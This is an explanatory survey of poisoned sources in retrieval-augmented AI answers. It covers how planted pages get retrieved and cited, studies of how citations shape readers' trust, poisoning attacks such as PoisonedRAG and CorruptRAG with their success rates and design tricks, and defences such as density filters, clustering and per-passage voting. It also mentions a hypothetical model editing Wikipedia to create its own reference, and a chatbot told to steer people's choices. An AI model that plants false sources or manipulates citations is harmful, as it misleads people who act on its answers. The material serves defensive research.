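# When AI systems cite poisoned sources: citation-backed persuasion in retrieval-augmented decision support

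## How a false source becomes a well-cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for that question. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do assistants that companies run over their own files and deep-research agents, which make many searches for one question and write a report with citations. RAG gives a model access to information newer or more specialised than its training data, and it lets readers check an answer by following the citations. Many people use these answers for decision support, meaning they read a recommendation and then decide for themselves what to buy, prescribe or invest in.

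The design also gives whoever writes the documents some control over the answer. A poisoned source is a document that someone has planted or altered so that an AI system will retrieve it and repeat its contents. If the system cites that document, the wrong answer comes with a working link, and a reader who follows it finds the false claim there. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and every part of the system may have worked normally.

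### From question to citation

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks an assistant which of two water filters removes lead, and the maker of the worse filter has published a web page of made-up test results.

The question goes first to a search component, the retriever, which may be a commercial search engine or an index of an organisation's own files cut into short passages. Many retrievers convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare the lists. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a paper on an early question-answering system from OpenAI, give the usual formula:

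p(passage | question) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(question))

A passage is more likely to be picked when its list of numbers is closer to the question's. Older retrievers instead count shared words, giving rare words more weight. Both methods score how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is accurate. A page written around the homeowner's likely wording will therefore score well. Commercial search engines help by filtering out some unreliable sites, but this happens outside the AI system, and the system's operator seldom controls it.

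Ranking then shortens the list. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses a typical research set-up, in which the model gets the top five passages of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word). Some products then filter the results again. With newer versions of Anthropic's *web search tool*, the company's model Claude can write and run code that keeps only the relevant results before they reach its input. This step also selects for relevance, and the filter maker's page is highly relevant.

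The surviving passages go into the model's input with the question and the operator's instructions. The model uses this input and what it learned in training to generate an answer one token at a time. The made-up test results may appear beside a genuine laboratory report, and the model receives both only as text.

Citations are added at or near the end of the process. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a paper on attacks against citations, describes two designs. In the more common one, the model generates a source marker in the same way as it generates words, and software turns the marker into a link. In the other, a separate pass over the finished draft adds the citations. Neither design requires the marker to name the document that the answer came from. Some providers have added safeguards. Anthropic, for example, guarantees that each citation from its *Citations* feature contains a valid pointer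 to one of the supplied documents. This prevents citations to nonexistent documents, but in the homeowner's case the citation would still link correctly to the made-up results.

### Who can write to the sources

How hard it is to plant a document depends on where the system searches. Many private collections take in outside material, even though outsiders cannot edit them directly. Customers upload forms, suppliers send product data, and an assistant with access to a mailbox indexes whatever arrives there. Guo's attacker is an ordinary contributor of this kind, who controls a single item, such as a page they maintain or a file they sent in, and cannot tamper with the model, the retriever or any other source.

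Anybody with an account can write to a forum or wiki, and moderators usually see a post only after it has appeared. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, where the main obstacle is the search ranking. People now work professionally on overcoming it through generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI systems will retrieve, use and cite them. Plenty of that work is honest marketing. Ranking well is easiest in a data void, a search term for which little or no reliable material exists. If nobody has independently tested the homeowner's filter, the maker's page may have no competition.

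An attacker also needs to know which sources a system draws on. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), an American research non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists two ways to find out. The attacker can read the product's public documentation, or question the system and note which sources it cites. Citations meant to help readers can therefore also help an attacker choose which sources to target.

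The reader may not be able to tell a reviewed source from an unreviewed one. With Anthropic's *Search results* feature, developers can have Claude cite their own documents the way it cites web pages, and each citation carries the source and title that the developer supplied. A manual that engineers reviewed and a file that a stranger uploaded can look alike in the answer unless the developer has recorded the difference.

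### Three questions that a citation leaves open

A citation raises three separate questions: whether the cited text contains the claim, whether that text produced the answer, and whether the claim is true. The answer can be yes to some and no to others, but a reader who sees a citation may assume it is yes to all three.

A citation has support if the claim is in the cited text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition. A source passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The wording need not match. For example, a paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, because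 a reader can do the subtraction.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factuality out of the test. They assumed that the source was sound and left its quality to other measures. This was sensible for catching models that make things up, but the assumption fails when the source is poisoned. The sentence "According to the maker's page, the filter removes all lead" is correct if the page says so, even if the claim about the filter is false.

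The document an answer cites may not be its causal source, which is the retrieved document whose removal would most change the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its training, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. The reader sees the same answer and citation as if the passage had been the source. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and report it for up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

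Khan and Bhuyan got lower figures with a much smaller model. They copied four words of the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then ran the question again. The citation moved to the edited passage for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one in eleven on another, and only 3% on a set drawn from web pages. These rates measure how often a small edit could move a citation, not how many citations are unfaithful when nobody interferes. Still, they show that the link between a citation and the origin of an answer can be weak. An attacker can exploit this to have a false claim credited to a trusted document, an attack called a displaced citation.

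The maker's page can contain the claim that its filter removes lead, and the answer can be based on that page, but the claim may still be false. Wallat and colleagues note in passing that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document contains false information.

Ordinary citation checking tests only whether the cited source supports the claim. Many checkers use a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, and newer ones use a language model. For example, the checker in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether the page supports the specific facts. The paper calls the last test "Fact Check" and its result factual accuracy. But the test compares the claim only with the cited page, so it rejects true claims that are missing from the page and accepts fabricated claims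 that appear there.

The results were poor even on this narrower question. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and pages were relevant at least 80% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of the claims passed the comparison. When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are serious faults, and newer models may well have fewer of them. Fixing them would do nothing about poisoning, however, because a model that copied a planted page word for word would get full marks.

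### Manipulated citations in MITRE ATLAS

In March 2025, MITRE added an entry called "Citations" to its ATLAS catalogue, for attacks that manipulate an AI system's citations to make its response appear trustworthy. The entry falls under a broader technique, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, which also covers links, suggested follow-up actions and document metadata. MITRE rates the citation attack as "Demonstrated", one level below the highest rating, "Realized".

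MITRE lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented citation, and a correct citation of data that the attacker supplied. Some are much easier for a reader or a checker to catch than others.

An invented citation points to a source that does not exist, and clicking the link will often expose it. But according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), existing benchmarks for deep-research agents checked whether a source supported the claim without verifying that the cited URLs existed. A wrong citation points to a real document that does not contain the claim. Finding this error requires reading the document, but checks of whether a source supports a claim are designed to catch it.

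The main subject here is the correct citation of attacker-supplied data. A reader who clicks such a citation finds a real page that supports the answer, and a test of whether the page produced the answer would also pass, because the answer did come from it. Some attackers hide instructions to the model in the text it retrieves, which is called indirect prompt injection, but MITRE notes in a related entry that crafted content can also work without such instructions. A plain false statement may be enough if the retriever ranks the page containing it highly.

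### Early statements of the worry

The people who built the first systems of this kind anticipated part of the problem. Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT by training GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to search the web through Bing, collect quotations and write an answer with references. Human labelers compared some 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. The references were meant to make the labelers' job feasible, since judging whether sources support a claim is far easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true.

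In the same paper, Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing whichever sources will persuade the labelers, whether or not that selection gives a fair picture of the evidence. They thought they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's readiness to accept the assumptions built into a question. They also worried that citations made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. They even imagined a model with access to web forms, which WebGPT didn't have, editing Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. When a source is poisoned, someone other than the model has planted the false information, but the reader still sees a citation that looks reliable.

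A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, measured the gap between support and truth. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, backed each answer with a quotation that the software forced to match the source exactly. Raters found the answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

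When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supported this with a genuine quotation from a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They also noted that if no web page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. The same problem arises when nobody has refuted a false claim about an obscure product.

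We can infer little about everyday use from the size of that gap, because TruthfulQA is an adversarial test and most of us can spot an advertising slogan. A poisoned source is harder to spot because its author is trying to disguise it. Menick and colleagues knew that their system passed on documents regardless of their origin. They did not think a list of approved sources would solve the problem, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest.

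### What one possibly planted page is worth

A small calculation helps show how much a single page should sway a careful reader who cannot rule out that somebody planted it. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose 20% of claims of a certain kind are true, and honest pages on the subject assert 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, 20 are true, and honest pages assert 16 of them. The other 80 are false, and honest pages assert 16 of those too. Half of the 32 asserted claims are true, so finding a claim on an honest page raises the probability that it is true from 20% to 50%.

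Now suppose there is an even chance that the page was planted to assert the claim regardless. The chance that the page asserts a true claim becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

and the chance that it asserts a false one becomes

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6

Of the same 100 claims, the reader now finds 18 true ones and 48 false ones asserted. An asserted claim therefore has an 18/66, or about 27%, chance of being true. The same page now moves the reader's estimate by 7 points instead of 30.

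The doubt lowers the ratio between the two chances. An honest page is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.2), while the doubtful page is only one and a half times as likely (0.9 against 0.6). A page that the reader knew to be planted would have a ratio of one and would not change the claim's probability. Even a one-in-ten chance of planting weakens the evidence, and the page then raises the claim's probability to only about 42%.

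A support check has the same result in all these cases because the claim is on the page each time. It doesn't measure the chance that the claim was planted. To estimate that, the reader has to know something about the claim's provenance, meaning where it came from and who handled it. Finding the claim on a second page helps only if that page has an independent origin. If the second page repeats the first, which is called copied corroboration, the claim stays at 27%.

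## What citations do to readers' trust

In experiments, many people trust an answer slightly more because it has a citation, and they never look at the source. A careful reader would give less weight to a cited page that somebody may have planted.

### Trust ratings with relevant and random citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a website where 303 paid volunteers each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The site randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five. The software cut each answer to three sentences, searched Google for related pages, and showed the results as small numbers after the text, so even the relevant citations played no part in producing the answer. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the software replaced these with web addresses from other people's questions. All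 participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. The gain is real but small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of the ratings' spread), and the four extra citations made no significant difference. These averages mix relevant and random citations. When Ding and colleagues separated them statistically, a citation added 0.39 points, but if it was random, the gain shrank by 0.27, to only about 0.13 points over no citation.

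Ding and colleagues write that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations participants had checked, and found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73). Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The weak evidence on random citations matters less for poisoned sources, because a poisoned page is on the topic of the question. The closer comparison is therefore with relevant citations, which did raise trust.

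*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, raised participants' trust in AI search results. On average, participants still trusted AI search less than ordinary search.

### Showing the model's confidence

Li and Aral highlighted the model's confidence in parts of its answer, an obvious remedy if citations make people too trusting. The highlighting made participants less willing to trust and share the information whether the confidence was high or low, so it deterred them generally and did little to help them separate good answers from bad.

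In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a right or wrong answer. Some versions showed high or low confidence, as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed source icons, with or without a remark such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", and a control version showed nothing extra. Both confidence and sources had small effects on how participants saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People who read a poisoned answer usually don't learn that it is wrong before they act on it.

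Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. One took a score of 100% to mean that the answer matched its source completely. Another assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

### How often readers open the links

People seem to check AI answers less than they report. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time. The most common methods they reported were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources.

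Observed rates of checking citations are much lower. Ding and colleagues counted a check when a participant only held the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. They recorded a check for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine AI systems and asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. The students still clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system, and about 12% of the time on ChatGPT, which had the highest rate of engagement. They were mostly satisfied with the answers.

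*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rates of opening sources. Its online participants opened a source in about 26% of the tasks that offered one, although 189 of the 308 never opened any. The rate was 63.8% among 16 other people who thought aloud for the researchers as they worked through questions. Being watched probably explains some of that difference. None of these studies measured how often people open sources in everyday use, where the rate could well be lower still.

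Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. This could mean that checking sources makes people doubt an answer, or that people check because they already doubt it. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because participants chose whether to check. Participants who checked a citation and found it was random did not trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions.

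*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 people who used the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser for searching and planning. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they had to check them. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees gave a plausible reason: a link makes it look as if the system "actually went in and did research".

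### When the sources are sound

Citations can also make readers more discerning, and the best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' main experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictitious AI model called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them real, relevant and generally accurate. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

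| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is what a designer would hope for. (Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

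The benefit is smaller in the format most assistants use. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, participants accepted 76.9% of its wrong answers, hardly fewer than when it gave the answer alone. Opening a source helped, but most participants who did so still accepted Theta's wrong answer, even though the sources were generally accurate. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% for participants who had sources but didn't open them.

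*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which citations linked each claim to the steps and results of the data analysis behind it. Readers with these citations tended to judge correct claims more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than readers who got no explanation. In another experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked data that an AI system had extracted from documents. They were less likely to notice errors when the system supplied its own explanation.

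The citations helped because the cited sources were accurate. If an accurate page contradicts an answer, the answer is probably wrong, so readers can use the disagreement to catch errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. One explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer."

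Live AI search products have often cited pages that don't support their answers. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people evaluate four AI search engines and found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. The answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. A May 2026 study, reported by Popular Science, found that the citations failed to support 11% of the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show a trend. But if systems do get better at citing, readers who check will find fewer mismatches, and the cited pages will confirm a larger share of the remaining errors.

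### When the cited page repeats the false claim

Checking a citation can expose a false claim if the cited page contradicts it. A poisoned page contains the claim, so a reader who was suspicious enough to click may come away reassured.

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could see whether the sources agreed with an answer, but not whether it was true. When Theta was right, its sources tended to agree with it, and participants accepted the answer 81.7% of the time if they opened a source and 74.8% of the time if they didn't. A false answer supported by a poisoned page would look much the same to a reader. If people respond to it in the same way, checking the source would make them slightly more likely to accept the false answer.

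Checking that a cited page contains the claim is a good habit, but it can mislead readers when some pages are poisoned, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, and the cited page contains the claim for 72 of those. If the 20 wrong answers are all the model's own mistakes, perhaps only 2 will match their pages, so an answer that passes the check is right 72 times out of 74, or 97%. Now suppose 10 of the wrong answers came from poisoned pages. All 10 match, along with 1 of the other 10, so an answer that passes is right 72 times out of 83, or 87%. The check still helps overall, but it catches none of the poisoned answers, and a reader who learned to rely on it before the poisoning began will be too confident in all of them.

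Besides checking whether the page contains the claim, readers can ask who published the page and why, and some poisoned pages will fail that test. In the water filter example, a homeowner who notices that the test results are on the maker's own website has good reason to discount them. Warren and colleagues' interviewees judged sources partly by reputation and said they trusted news organisations, government websites and academic papers. Judging by reputation would protect them from a crude fake on an unknown site, but much less from a false claim in a wiki they already use.

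No published experiment seems to have tested the argument directly. The closest is a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, in which only six participants answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with a working link, either to a source that supported it or to something unrelated, which participants could view by pressing a button. After viewing the source, they adopted the answer 57.8% of the time if it matched and 16.1% if it didn't. Adding "I'm not sure" to the answer raised how often participants checked the source from 30% to 70%.

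In the pilot, readers responded to whether the page matched the answer, as the argument assumes. A wrong answer with a matching source would closely resemble the case of a poisoned page, but Sohn and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong answers. Taken together, their figures imply that participants adopted nearly all the mismatched answers they hadn't checked, but only about 62% of the matched ones. This is odd, because people who had not opened the source should have had little way to tell the two apart. The pilot had only six participants, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

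A proper test would give people false answers and randomly assign who opens the cited page, so that checkers and non-checkers start out equally suspicious. It would also vary whether the page contradicts the answer, confirms it, or is unrelated to it.

Instead of opening the cited link, readers can search elsewhere, which was among the most common methods in Warren and colleagues' survey. This works if the search finds an independent source. Seymour and colleagues found that people checking Copilot's answers often went to the same sources Copilot had used. In a data void, a reader could easily return to the poisoned page and mistake it for independent confirmation.

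### Choices with something at stake

Most of these experiments measured ratings or quiz answers, and a person who rates an answer 8 out of 10 may still not act on it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured a real choice. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book to receive afterward, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants.

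When sponsored books appeared near the top of the search results, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2%. Fewer than one in four of those participants reported noticing any bias. Warning people in advance and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

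The experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows that what a chatbot writes about a product can change what people choose, and that a plain label may not undo the effect. However, the experiment did not vary citations, and its chatbot was instructed to sell. Someone who poisons a source has less control, because the model may repeat the sales pitch or reduce it to one dull line.

Participants made a real choice, but it was not very important to them. When Salvi and colleagues offered one dollar in place of the book, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, depending on the version of the experiment. They had little reason to resist the chatbot's advice. People choosing a medicine or an investment might be more careful. Warren and colleagues found that participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the chatbot displayed beside them, and 39% of users in their survey said that important subjects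 prompted them to double-check.

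## Laboratory studies of poisoned document collections

To study how poisoned sources get into answers, researchers have mostly added false texts to fixed document collections, such as a copy of Wikipedia. They can then count how many planted texts an attack needs and how often a defence stops it.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that most later work extends or defends against. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer in advance. In the running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook, best known for running Apple. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read the existing texts or access the language model. In the harder version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. In the easier version, the attacker has a copy of it, which is realistic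 when a system uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the k texts the retriever passes to the model (k was five in most of the tests). The generation condition is that the model would give the attacker's chosen answer if it read only this text. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it very closely but contains no answer, while a persuasive false article may be worded so differently from the question that the retriever doesn't select it. Zou and colleagues had a language model write the false content, checked that it produced the chosen answer, and kept the whole text close to the question's wording.

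They also tested texts built for only one condition. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, texts that only repeated the question filled every slot but produced the wanted answer just 3% of the time. False articles with nothing added to aid retrieval filled about half the slots and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts built for both conditions succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the retriever found the false articles without that aid, and they succeeded every time.

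The table gives the attack success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. This rate is the share of target questions for which the system gave the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each dataset. MS-MARCO is a collection of web documents gathered with Microsoft's Bing search engine.

| Model | Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) | HotpotQA (5.2 million) | MS-MARCO (8.8 million) |
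|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of these questions correctly with PaLM 2. Having a copy of the retriever helped the attacker little, because the success rates were already high without one.

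The size of the collection hardly matters, even when it holds millions of texts, because a planted text competes only with the few honest ones on the same subject. In the main test, the attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the texts that reached the model were poisoned, which makes the high success rates less surprising.

When the retriever returned 50 texts, only five of them planted, the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. It was also weaker against an agent that searched in several steps (52% to 72% success) and against two designs that assess the retrieved texts before or while answering (70% to 87%). The two designs mainly check whether a text is relevant to the question, and the planted texts meet that test.

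An operator would have trouble noticing the poisoning. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned collection 1,000 questions that the planted texts did not target. The retriever returned a planted text for only three, and none of the answers changed.

### What the set-up leaves out

In these experiments, the false texts are already in the collection when the first question is asked, so the success rates don't reflect how hard it is to insert them. That difficulty depends on who is allowed to write to the collection.

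Each quiz question has one short answer, so software can score the attack by searching the output for the attacker's chosen answer. This method slightly overstates the attack's success. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Requests for advice are harder to score because a model can recommend the attacker's product with reservations or as one of three options.

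Only the researchers read the answers, so the success rate counts wrong outputs, not misled people. GPT-4 made up the target answers, which only had to be wrong, and many readers would reject the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. A real attacker would pick something more believable. The tests also didn't examine citations. Guo's CiteShade adds a third condition, concerning the document the answer cites.

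All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and most later studies of fixed collections also use small or old models. The exact rates from these studies are therefore a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026. The mechanism is more likely to apply to current assistants, because any system that answers from retrieved text must determine how much to rely on it.

### One planted text among honest ones

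Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer. Planting that many takes effort and makes detection more likely. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses a single text per question. The text counters the honest texts by presenting their answer as out of date, which exploits the tendency of language models to trust recent information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. A second version rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it also affects related questions. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG had higher success rates than four earlier attacks and that four defences failed to stop it.

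Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, extended single-document attacks to questions that involve several linked facts. They tested six models and reported higher success rates than earlier methods.

Planted texts do not always need to be a majority of the retrieved documents to succeed. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed one PoisonedRAG text alongside nine other retrieved documents and tested the attack on three small open models. With no defence, it succeeded for 32% to 61% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

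Zhang and colleagues took 50 queries from Natural Questions, with no attack under way, and had a language model judge which of the top five retrieved texts were truly relevant. For most queries, fewer than three were, and the rest were on the right subject but didn't help with the answer. A planted text that states an answer outright may therefore compete with only one or two relevant texts, however many documents surround it.

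*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* examines such mixtures more carefully. Yigit-Sert (2026) took 100 questions about common misconceptions and first asked two models to answer them from memory. GPT-4o got 74 right and LLaMA-3.1-8B got 49. Yigit-Sert then gave the models three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false, and told them to answer again, choosing the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows how often a model then missed a question it had got right from memory.

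| False passages | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One of three | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two of three | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| All three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the first row, GPT-4o lost more than a third of its correct answers when given only honest passages, so most of the losses in the later rows are not due to poisoning. The honest passages came from an automatic Wikipedia search that nobody checked by hand, and some probably didn't contain the answer. When one of the three passages was false, GPT-4o got only about three more of the 74 questions wrong. This effect is far smaller than the one Quan and colleagues found, but the model could already answer these questions, and the false passages were not designed to force one particular reply.

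False passages changed the wording of wrong answers more than their number. Yigit-Sert rated each answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive, then compared the average for wrong answers with and without false passages. One false passage raised the average by 1.17 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for LLaMA, and three raised it by about 1.6 for both. Since the scale stops at 2, wrong answers given without false passages must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most were hedged. With false passages, the models stated their errors flatly. One told the user that the human brain has about 97 billion neurons, when the test's correct figure was 86 billion.

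This matters for decision support because a hedged wrong answer at least gives the reader a reason to look further. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from two models, a few dozen wrong answers in each condition, and hand ratings of tone.

### Filtering out planted texts

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts the defences by the stage at which they act: retrieving documents, ranking results, writing the answer, or tracing what went wrong afterwards. Filters try to remove planted texts before the model reads them.

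Zou and colleagues found that several simple defenses failed. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, can expose garbled writing, but the planted texts read normally because a language model had written them. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text was worded differently. Rephrasing the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%.

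A better clue comes from the two conditions themselves. A planted text has to match the question and push an answer, usually in a short space, so words from the question and answer crowd it. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this into a score. A small language model answers the question from each retrieved text alone, and the filter then computes

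density = (occurrences in the text of words shared with the question or answer) / (number of different words in the text)

The filter counts close synonyms as shared words and drops any text that scores 0.2 or more. In a hypothetical example, a short planted text with 25 different words and 10 occurrences of shared words scores 0.4, so the filter drops it. An encyclopedia paragraph with 80 different words and 8 occurrences scores 0.1, so the filter keeps it.

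If the threshold is too high, planted texts get through, but if it is too low, the filter discards legitimate texts that answer the question concisely. Edemacu and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on this score, perplexity and two other measures. They report performance close to that of an unattacked system. But they trained and tested the classifier on texts made in the style of PoisonedRAG, and a more loosely written false article should look much more like a legitimate one.

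*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a filter that looks for groups of similar texts. Texts planted for the same question come from the same process and resemble one another, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG uses K-means clustering to divide the retrieved texts into two clusters and treats a very tight one as suspect. It then compares the remaining texts with the model's own knowledge. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also relies on this similarity and removes texts that are too close to the centre of a cluster.

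A single planted text cannot be detected as part of a group, but TrustRAG still held the success rate of a lone PoisonedRAG text to between 8% and 24% in Quan and colleagues' tests. Most of this protection probably came from the comparison with the model's own knowledge. That comparison would help much less with new products or recent events, which the model's knowledge does not cover and for which people most need retrieval.

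### Letting each passage vote

A system can limit how much any one text counts without having to identify the planted text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called RobustRAG that does this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only its own answer. The system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. For free text, one method counts how many answers contain each keyword, so "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" both support "Everest". The model then writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again.

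Suppose a homeowner asks whether a certain water filter removes lead, and the retriever returns seven unpoisoned passages and three poisoned ones. The correct answer is no. If all seven unpoisoned passages address the question, the vote is seven to three for no.

Now suppose the filter is obscure. Two of the honest passages report that it fails to remove lead. The other five discuss water filters in general, so the model answers "I don't know" for each of those. The false answer wins by three votes to two, although honest passages outnumber poisoned ones seven to three. Retrieving more passages won't help if they don't cover this filter either.

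Xiang and colleagues prove that a vote is safe by counting only the honest votes and comparing the winning answer's lead over the runner-up with the number of planted passages. If the lead is larger, no planted text can change the result, whatever it contains. The lead is seven in the first case, which is more than the three planted passages, but only two in the obscure case. The rule also shows why an attacker might back an error that is already in circulation. If five honest passages give the right answer and two repeat an old mistake, the lead is three, and three planted votes for the mistake produce a tie.

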